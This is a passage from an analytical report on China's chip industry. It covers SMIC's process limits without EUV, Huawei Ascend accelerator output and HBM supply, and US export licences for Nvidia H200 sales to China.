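where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor $k$ depends on how well the fab controls the process and cannot go below 0.25. With $k = 0.28$, an immersion scanner ($\lambda = 193$ nm, $NA = 1.35$) can print a pitch of 80 nm. An EUV machine ($\lambda = 13.5$ nm, $NA = 0.33$) could print 23 nm, although fabs usually stay nearer 30 nm. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so SMIC has to build them from a coarser pattern.

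To halve the pitch of a set of printed lines, the fab coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving only the parts on the sides of the lines, called spacers. It then removes the lines, and the two spacers left by each line serve as the pattern for the layer underneath. Repeating the procedure on the spacers halves the pitch again, so a pattern printed at 130 nm goes to 65 nm and then 32.5 nm.

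The resulting lines are continuous, but a circuit needs gaps in them. The fab prints the gaps with additional masks, and it needs several masks where the gaps are less than 80 nm apart. A layer that takes one or two EUV exposures can take four or five with DUV, plus the deposition, etching and cleaning steps in between. Each extra exposure must also align with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

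An industry rule of thumb is that each mask adds a day or more to a wafer's time in the fab, so 25 extra masks would delay deliveries, and every experiment that needs a finished wafer, by about a month. The extra steps also reduce yield. Suppose that SMIC needs 200 more operations than a fab with EUV and that each adds 0.0005 fatal defects per square centimetre. By the Poisson formula, the resulting 0.1 extra defects per square centimetre would alone ruin about 13% of 140 mm² phone processors but nearly half of 665 mm² accelerator dies.

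### What the Kirin 9030 shows about SMIC's process

SMIC doesn't describe its advanced processes publicly, so most of what outsiders know comes from taking apart Huawei's phones. Analysts call the generations N+1, N+2 and N+3. N+1 appeared in a cryptocurrency mining chip in 2022, and N+2 appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023. Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones use the Kirin 9030 processor, which is made with N+3.

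Ahmad and Wagner used an electron microscope to measure thin slices of a Kirin 9030 and of a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small blocks of transistors in rows of fixed height, so density depends mainly on cell height and the pitch of the transistor gates.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
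| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The figures for N+2 are calculated from the reductions that Ahmad and Wagner give, and its density figure assumes that only the cell's height and width changed. N+3 is denser than N6 only because its cells are 5% shorter at the same gate pitch. SMIC shortened the cells by using quadruple patterning for the transistor fins and the finest wires, and by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the gate. TSMC did not need quadruple patterning for N6's wires.

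N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's 18A laptop chips, which have a 36 nm pitch. Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison cherry-picked. 18A delivers power through the back of the chip, which lets Intel space the wires on the front farther apart. N+3's density is well below that of commercial 5 nm processes, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, and about half that of the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin.

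The efficiency gap is wider. Apple's low-power processor core is 20% faster at integer work than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt, while the Kirin core draws 4.5 watts, so Apple's core does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs, which resemble high-end cores of about 2021. Two of the three types of Kirin core also did not hold their rated top speeds.

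SMIC can go somewhat further with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 with about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process and a possible N+5 that moves some wiring to the back of the wafer. Each change needed for N+4 is plausible on its own, but together they would probably take longer and leave less margin for error than the step from N+2 to N+3 did. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips because the yield on such large dies would be too low.

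Huawei has reduced that problem by using smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its main accelerator of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm² each, which Epoch AI expects SMIC to make on N+3. No outsider has a measured yield for either chip. For illustration, Epoch AI uses a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Kirin die, which corresponds to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives these results for Ascend.

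| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

A wafer of the smaller dies produces more than three times as many accelerators and about twice as much working silicon. Spare units would raise the yield of both die sizes, as they do for Nvidia.

### Ascend output in 2025 and the dies from TSMC

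In 2025, Huawei had a large stock of dies made in Taiwan, so it did not depend on SMIC alone. TSMC had made them for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not under US restrictions at the time. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend accelerator. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

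Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in this way. Epoch AI values the wafers at about $500 million. The two figures are consistent. At $10,000 a wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies of 665 mm². At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about half of those dies would have no defects, and dies with a few faulty units switched off could make up the rest of the 2.9 million.

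These dies were enough for nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes. Without TSMC's dies, Huawei would have needed roughly 128,000 SMIC wafers for the 2025 output alone, or nearly 11,000 a month, at 14 working dies per wafer.

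Estimates of Ascend output differ by a factor of four for 2025.

| Origin | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | |
| Bloomberg, from unnamed sources | About 300,000 of the 910C | 600,000 of the 910C, up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | At most 300,000 with domestic HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

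Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, gave Congress the lowest figure as an estimate of Huawei's production capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays the Bloomberg report. The number of TSMC dies used in finished accelerators probably explains most of the difference between the 2025 estimates. If SMIC had supplied every die, 200,000 accelerators would have needed about 3,000 wafers a month, a reasonable volume for a new process that also had to make phone chips. The Commerce Department did not explain its figure, so this is only a possible interpretation.

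The high estimates are not independent of each other either. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data for several inputs, and its estimated stock of 13 million HBM stacks matches the total Patel and colleagues give.

### Memory explains the spread for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Ascend output to fall in 2026 as Huawei ran out of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects output to almost double. Both think SMIC can make enough dies, so they disagree about memory supply.

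The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, enough for about 875,000 Huawei 910C chips at eight stacks each. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's stock to 13 million stacks.

Epoch AI estimates how much of that stock was left. It assumes that the stacks held 16 gigabytes each and that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including the memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910C chips. The use of smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stock for another 150,000.

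| Ascend model, 2026 | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary DRAM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the 1.5 million units therefore use no HBM. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei aims the chip at prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Patel and colleagues' forecast was so much lower mainly because they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale use.

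The quantity of smuggled HBM is the weakest input to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI infers it from sudden jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggled HBM, the estimate would still be about 1.3 million.

Shipments so far are consistent with the higher forecast. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Huawei would need to ship another 928,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. The IDC figure is almost twice the number that Patel and colleagues estimated Huawei could make in the whole year with domestic HBM, so Huawei must have found other memory.

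Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators match the arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's 2026 output matches that of 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese HBM, it would stay around 1% until 2028.

### Why CXMT makes so little HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They estimate that this will rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later.

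CXMT's yields are low. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the DRAM dies for an eight-layer HBM3 stack pass their tests and that stacking succeeds 70% of the time, for an overall yield of about 25%. They think cracking, warping and heat in the stack are the hardest problems, and that twelve-layer stacks would have lower yields.

These figures give roughly the same result as Epoch AI's 240,000 accelerators. If an accelerator is finished five months after its HBM wafers are started, those completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. That is around 100,000 wafers in total if CXMT expanded steadily. If each DRAM die stores 24 gigabits on 145 mm², a wafer holds 432 dies and produces about 13 good eight-layer stacks. Huawei would get roughly 1.1 million stacks if it took three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. With four stacks per accelerator and a fifth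 of the packages failing, that would be enough for about 225,000 of the 950DT.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to move slowly on HBM, since it earns more from ordinary DRAM during the shortage. Its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, and its revenue in the third quarter was seven times what it was a year before. Its prospectus for a stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and their forecast for 2027 and 2028 depends on that pressure.

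### Whether memory or logic is the limit in late 2026

For accelerators that need HBM, memory clearly limited production more than logic wafers did in 2026. At the yields above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 53,000 wafers, or 4,400 a month, including packaging losses. The 910C might need up to 3,700 more a month once the remaining TSMC dies run out. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, growing to 60,000 in 2026. If that is right, Huawei's accelerators use less than a seventh of the 2026 capacity.

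SMIC's accounts suggest it has much less room than that. Its 300 mm wafers brought in about $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Selling 60,000 advanced wafers a month at $10,000 each would have brought in $1.8 billion of that, leaving $0.6 billion for all its older 300 mm products. Yet mature processes, at 28 nm and above, account for the great majority of SMIC's output, according to an analysis by Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, reported in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. SMIC may charge less than $10,000, or much of the estimated capacity may be idle or not yet built. Advanced output of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month would fit the accounts better.

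Phones use a good part of that. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023 (Global Times, 2026). At about 310 good chips a wafer, that averages over 8,000 wafers a month. Other accelerator designers also need SMIC's wafers. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, would have to compete with Huawei for those wafers. IDC's figures imply that Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 accelerators in the first half.

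The 950PR also suggests that something besides HBM is in short supply. Its ordinary memory would take about 4,000 CXMT wafers a month, little more than 1% of CXMT's capacity. With plenty of logic dies and packaging, Huawei could make several million of these chips, but it planned 750,000. Customers may not want more of a chip specialised for one stage of the work, but if they do, dies or packaging would be the limit. Analysts quoted by Zhang list HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as constraints.

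As CXMT expands, the limit will probably move towards logic. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei by 2028, down from 73 times, counting only Huawei's Chinese supply. Over the same years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about three times to nine.

### SMIC's results and its forecast for 2027

The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 33.9% from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, and its net profit more than doubled to $428.4 million. Its lines ran at 97.3% of capacity, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of revenue, up from 86.2% a year earlier. World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍* gives its monthly capacity as 1.116 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers, or about 496,000 wafers at 300 mm.

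Very little of this growth came from accelerators. Demand for the chips around them, such as power-management chips, grew faster than expected, and industrial and automotive sales rose 26% in a quarter. Tung calculates that SMIC's share of the world foundry market has stayed between 5.3% and 5.7% since 2022, because the fastest growth has been in advanced processes. He also counts $2.72 billion of government subsidies between 2018 and 2025, equal to 49% of SMIC's operating profit in those years. Without them, SMIC would have made an operating loss in four of the eight years. SMIC's gross margin was 29.9%, compared with TSMC's 66.4%.

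On 13 November Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the prevailing view was that the industry would face a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). He added that AI memory might be roughly in balance after the middle of 2028 while computing chips stayed short.

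Zhao's forecast is weak evidence by itself, because a foundry that is selling capacity and raising prices gains when customers expect a shortage. But it is consistent with TSMC's dates for new N3 fabs and with Chiam and colleagues' view that TSMC would need about two years from March 2026 to catch up. SMIC also has its own supply problem with tools. UDN's *中芯國際聯合CEO趙海軍開金口 示警2027年半導體產能緊缺* reports that Zhao said tool delivery times were getting longer worldwide and some dates remained uncertain. He expected this to affect the timing of spending but not SMIC's expansion plans for 2026.

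### Chinese lithography: claims and evidence

Chinese companies have made the most visible progress with the least demanding machines. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography machine maker, exhibited a model of a new dry scanner, which has no water under the lens. SMEE says that several units have together processed more than 10 million wafers at leading Chinese chipmakers and were available over 92% of the time. Ma repeats these claims from SMEE's statement in the Global Times, but no independent test supports them.

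Even if they are true, a dry scanner cannot replace ASML's immersion machines. Using the same 193 nm light and a lens aperture of 0.93, it could print a pitch of about 116 nm at best, according to the earlier formula. That is too coarse for N+3's transistors and lower wires, but seven of N+3's upper wiring layers have pitches of 128 nm or more. A good Chinese dry scanner could print those layers and free ASML's machines for finer ones.

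An immersion machine would matter more to SMIC in the next few years. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to a Huawei-backed toolmaker. A machine under test is still some way from printing critical layers every day, and neither SMIC nor Yuliangsheng has published results.

Reporting on China's effort to build an EUV lithography machine comes from unnamed sources. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The machine filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. No outsider has published measurements of the machine.

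Besides producing EUV light, a production machine has to keep the source bright enough to expose well over a hundred wafers an hour, reflect the light off mirrors smooth to a fraction of a nanometre, and position each wafer with similar accuracy in a vacuum. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines didn't reach the market in volume until 2019. The Chinese team should need less time, because it knows the approach works and can hire people who have done it.

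Epoch AI thinks Chinese advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030, but offers no separate evidence about the prototype. The forecast seems reasonable given ASML's history. SMIC would still need several years to develop a process around a new machine, so an EUV tool that worked in 2028 would do little for Ascend output before the early 2030s. Even in state media, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute said that advanced manufacturing still lagged behind the global leaders (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

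### How far assured demand speeds learning

SMIC has the customers that Samsung lacked at 3 nm. Huawei buys tens of millions of small phone chips a year, accepts yields that would drive away customers who could buy elsewhere, and pays for chips that are several years behind the best. SMIC has moved through three versions of its 7 nm process in about four years, and density rose by about 22% from N+2 to N+3. Intel's own product groups were loyal customers for its 10 nm process, but Intel still struggled for years with quadruple patterning, which SMIC also uses. SMIC had the advantage that TSMC had already shown 7 nm chips could be made without EUV.

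Urgent orders can also interfere with learning. UDN's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成* (2026) reports Zhao's explanation that SMIC ran fewer engineering and research wafers in the third quarter because customers were pressing for deliveries. This helped raise the gross margin by 4.6 percentage points. SMIC planned to run more of these wafers in the fourth quarter and expected its margin to fall to between 26% and 28%, partly for that reason. If Hatch and Mowery are right that yield rises through deliberate engineering work, SMIC gave up some learning to ship more chips. SMIC does not say whether the cuts affected its advanced lines.

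The controls also close some of the channels through which, according to Goldberg and colleagues, latecomers learn from the leaders. SMIC's advanced lines have no large foreign customers and no American service engineers. Engineers still move between companies, and CXMT has hired heavily from South Korea and Taiwan, but SMIC has to solve many problems that TSMC solved years ago with help from toolmakers.

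How much volume can do depends on where the defects come from. A wafer's defect density is roughly

$$D = n \times d$$

where $n$ is the number of operations and $d$ the average number of fatal defects that each one adds. Practice lowers $d$. Without EUV, $n$ stays high and rises with each generation. If SMIC halved $d$ on N+3, the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise from 35% to 59% in the earlier example, and Huawei would get two-thirds more dies from the same wafers. But the chips would be no denser and would use as much power as before, and none of this would make more HBM.

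The Chinese government is also spreading SMIC's know-how to other chipmakers. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government is making SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to Huali, a Shanghai foundry. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, completed its purchase of Huali in the third quarter of 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*). TrendForce reports that several Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China are also preparing to make advanced chips. More fabs reduce China's dependence on SMIC and make controls aimed at one company less effective, but in the short run they spread scarce experienced engineers across more production lines.

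Huawei also gets around the tool limits by stacking logic dies on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. By Huawei's own figures, its Kirin 9050 phone chip, which is in mass production, has about 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous chip, counting both layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which suit an immature method because they are small and run cool. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect density, if the fab didn't test the dies before stacking them, half of the two-layer stacks of 137 mm² dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would.

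Ascend chips will follow later, but sources give different dates. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to use its new "Tao" architecture in the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030. Both could be right, because Huawei uses the Tao name for more design changes than stacking alone. Nvidia plans to ship an accelerator with stacked logic in 2028, reportedly using TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

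## US licences for selling AI chips to China

Nvidia would be Huawei's strongest competitor in China if both governments let it sell there. The United States has restricted Nvidia's best accelerators since October 2022, and Nvidia has responded by designing weaker ones for Chinese buyers. On 8 December 2025 President Trump loosened the restrictions, saying Nvidia could sell China its H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and combines the H100's processor with faster memory. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes it as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China.

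Accelerators were scarce by then, so every chip sold to China could make an American buyer wait longer. The Commerce Department therefore made factory capacity a condition of the licence.

### What exporters must certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, published the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 15 January. Until then the agency had presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now judges applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900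 and 6,000. Blackwell's TPP is about 40,000.

The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that:

- the exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times";
- no foundry capacity anywhere that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users will go to the chips for China;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to US customers.

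The seller must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, submit the buyer's procedures for screening remote users, and have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must go there first to qualify. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chip arrives.

The promise about foundry capacity is hard to verify because it depends on what would have happened without the exports. Nvidia knows how it would have used its own wafers. But if it had ordered fewer, TSMC would have decided who got the rest, perhaps AMD or a Chinese phone chip designer. Because every line is full, a strict reading would rule out almost any newly made H200 and allow only chips from stock. But the rule does not define "normal lead times", so if every customer waits a year, a year could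 count as normal. The agency says it will routinely check the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters of the risk in the title of its note, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau – But Adds Compliance Burdens and Certification Risk*.

The 50% cap is calculated from all shipments since the product went on sale, so H200s that US customers bought in 2024 and 2025 count towards China's allowance. Nvidia could therefore send its entire current H200 output to China and still comply. The cap is measured in units in the rule's introduction and in total processing performance in its binding text, but for a single model the two give the same share.

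The cap limits total sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had sold about 4 million Hopper accelerators of all models. Even if all of them had been H200s sold in America, the cap would have been half that, or 2 million, and the actual cap is probably well below 2 million.

### Few of the licensed chips reached China

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The figures come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list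 of companies it says have ties to China's military. Together they account for 31% of the approvals, which Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing". Commerce replied that a January rule had added significant security requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

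None of these chips had shipped by May. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, Beijing was the main obstacle.

Beijing had already told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips in August 2025, citing security, after Washington had cleared the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that 700,000 H20s for Chinese customers sat idle, with finished dies held at the packaging company Amkor. A month later, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Huang replied that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση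 από την Κίνα*.

Chinese officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 import. In July 2026 the press reported that officials would allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so companies can keep chips there under a US licence without bringing them into the mainland.

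By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 96,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the total may also include other Hopper products. Nvidia may not yet have booked revenue for chips that its customers can't import, or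 the stockpile may be much smaller than the sources said.

### Huang's resignation and the rules that followed

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement.

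On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why. The scandal may have played a part, but Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University pointed out in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that Beijing had already refused most of the chips. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied it. Reports from the following two weeks do not mention shipments resuming.

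The January rule stayed in place, but the government tightened others. A rule issued on 16 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Kress expected no loss because other customers were waiting for the same chips. This weakens the claim that sales to China don't reduce the supply to other buyers. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List.

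### Bills that would put American buyers first

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before a chipmaker could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill in late 2025. Under the January rule, the exporter certifies that Americans are not waiting longer, but a US customer who disagrees has no right to claim the chips.

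Banks then promoted the AI Overwatch Act. The original version, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By December the bill had become a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

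In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. Congress had not yet passed the package. As reported, none of the three measures would restore priority for American buyers. H200 sales would apparently remain possible, because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to US companies. When Banks reminded him that he had called the Gain AI Act "detrimental" to the United States, Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

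### Does a China-bound H200 displace another chip?

Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock, which would use no new factory capacity. It told customers it would then add production capacity and open orders for it in the second quarter of 2026. According to Business Standard, H200s had become scarce because Nvidia had largely moved on to Blackwell and Rubin.

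A new H200 competes most directly with Blackwell for production capacity, since both use TSMC's 5 nm process family, HBM3E memory and CoWoS packaging. The packaging figures below are approximate.

| | H200 | Blackwell | H200 as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies of about 800 mm² | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| HBM3E stacks | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Accelerators per packaging wafer | 29 | 16 | 55% |
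| TPP | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40% |

Each H200 takes between half and three-quarters of the inputs needed for a Blackwell but has only 40% of its arithmetic speed. If memory is the limit, the stacks in four H200s, six in each, could instead have gone into three Blackwells, which together have almost twice the arithmetic speed of the four H200s.

The substitution isn't perfect. The H200 uses the older CoWoS-S packaging, while Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, and TSMC can't move all of its equipment freely between them. The newest Blackwells also have taller memory stacks, and an H200 needs only about half as many gigabytes of memory.

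If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and 80,000 came from old stock, the other 520,000 used inputs that could have made 260,000 to 390,000 Blackwells, depending on which input was scarcest. That is around 3% to 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's revenue is the better guide and China bought fewer than 100,000 H200s, the loss is at most tens of thousands of Blackwells.

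The effect on TSMC's 3 nm shortage is tiny in either case. At 42 usable dies per wafer, 520,000 H200s need about 12,400 wafers, less than half a percent of a year's supply at 3 to 5 nm. Orders for 4 nm wafers delay the conversion of 5 nm tools to 3 nm, but an order of this size would cause hardly any delay. The effect on memory and packaging supply is larger.

The conditions on capacity may also not apply to Nvidia's biggest Chinese orders. CNA cites an October report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. If the card needs no licence, Nvidia doesn't have to certify anything to sell it. Graphics cards normally don't use HBM or CoWoS, but they still need processor wafers. Three million cards would take 30,000 wafers at 100 good dies per wafer, compared with about 21,000 wafers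 for all 879,000 licensed accelerators.

A chip that sits in Hong Kong is the worst outcome for supply, because making it used memory and packaging that American customers wanted, and no Chinese company is using it. The rule requires the exporter to show that the US has enough chips, but it doesn't require evidence that Beijing will let the exported chips in.

### Would imports take customers from Huawei?

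Huang argues that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. On this view, companies such as Alibaba prefer Nvidia and buy from Huawei only when they have to. Each H200 they buy is an order that Huawei doesn't get, so Huawei has less revenue for its next design and its foundry, SMIC, makes fewer wafers on which to improve its yield. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some US officials also seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell and Rubin could slow China's push for independence. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

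Opponents of the sales answer that Huawei has more customers than it can supply. SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips, sells nearly everything it can produce, so an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without displacing an Ascend.

The two sides disagree about how much unmet demand there is. If Chinese designers can make $S$ accelerators, imports are $M$ and demand is $D$, all in units of equal speed, then

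$$\text{lost Chinese sales} = \max(0,\ S + M - D)$$

Huawei loses no sales to imports until they exceed the gap between demand and domestic supply. Licence requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that this gap is very large. Companies ask for more than they need in a shortage, but even half the requested number is nearly twice what Commerce approved. Prices also point to a large gap. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier.

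The supply side looks much the same. SMIC's lines were almost full in the third quarter of 2026, though it publishes no separate figure for its advanced ones. Memory limited the supply of Ascend chips with HBM more than orders did, and losing some customers would not change that. Weaker demand might even have helped SMIC improve its process by freeing capacity for the engineering wafers it had cut back.

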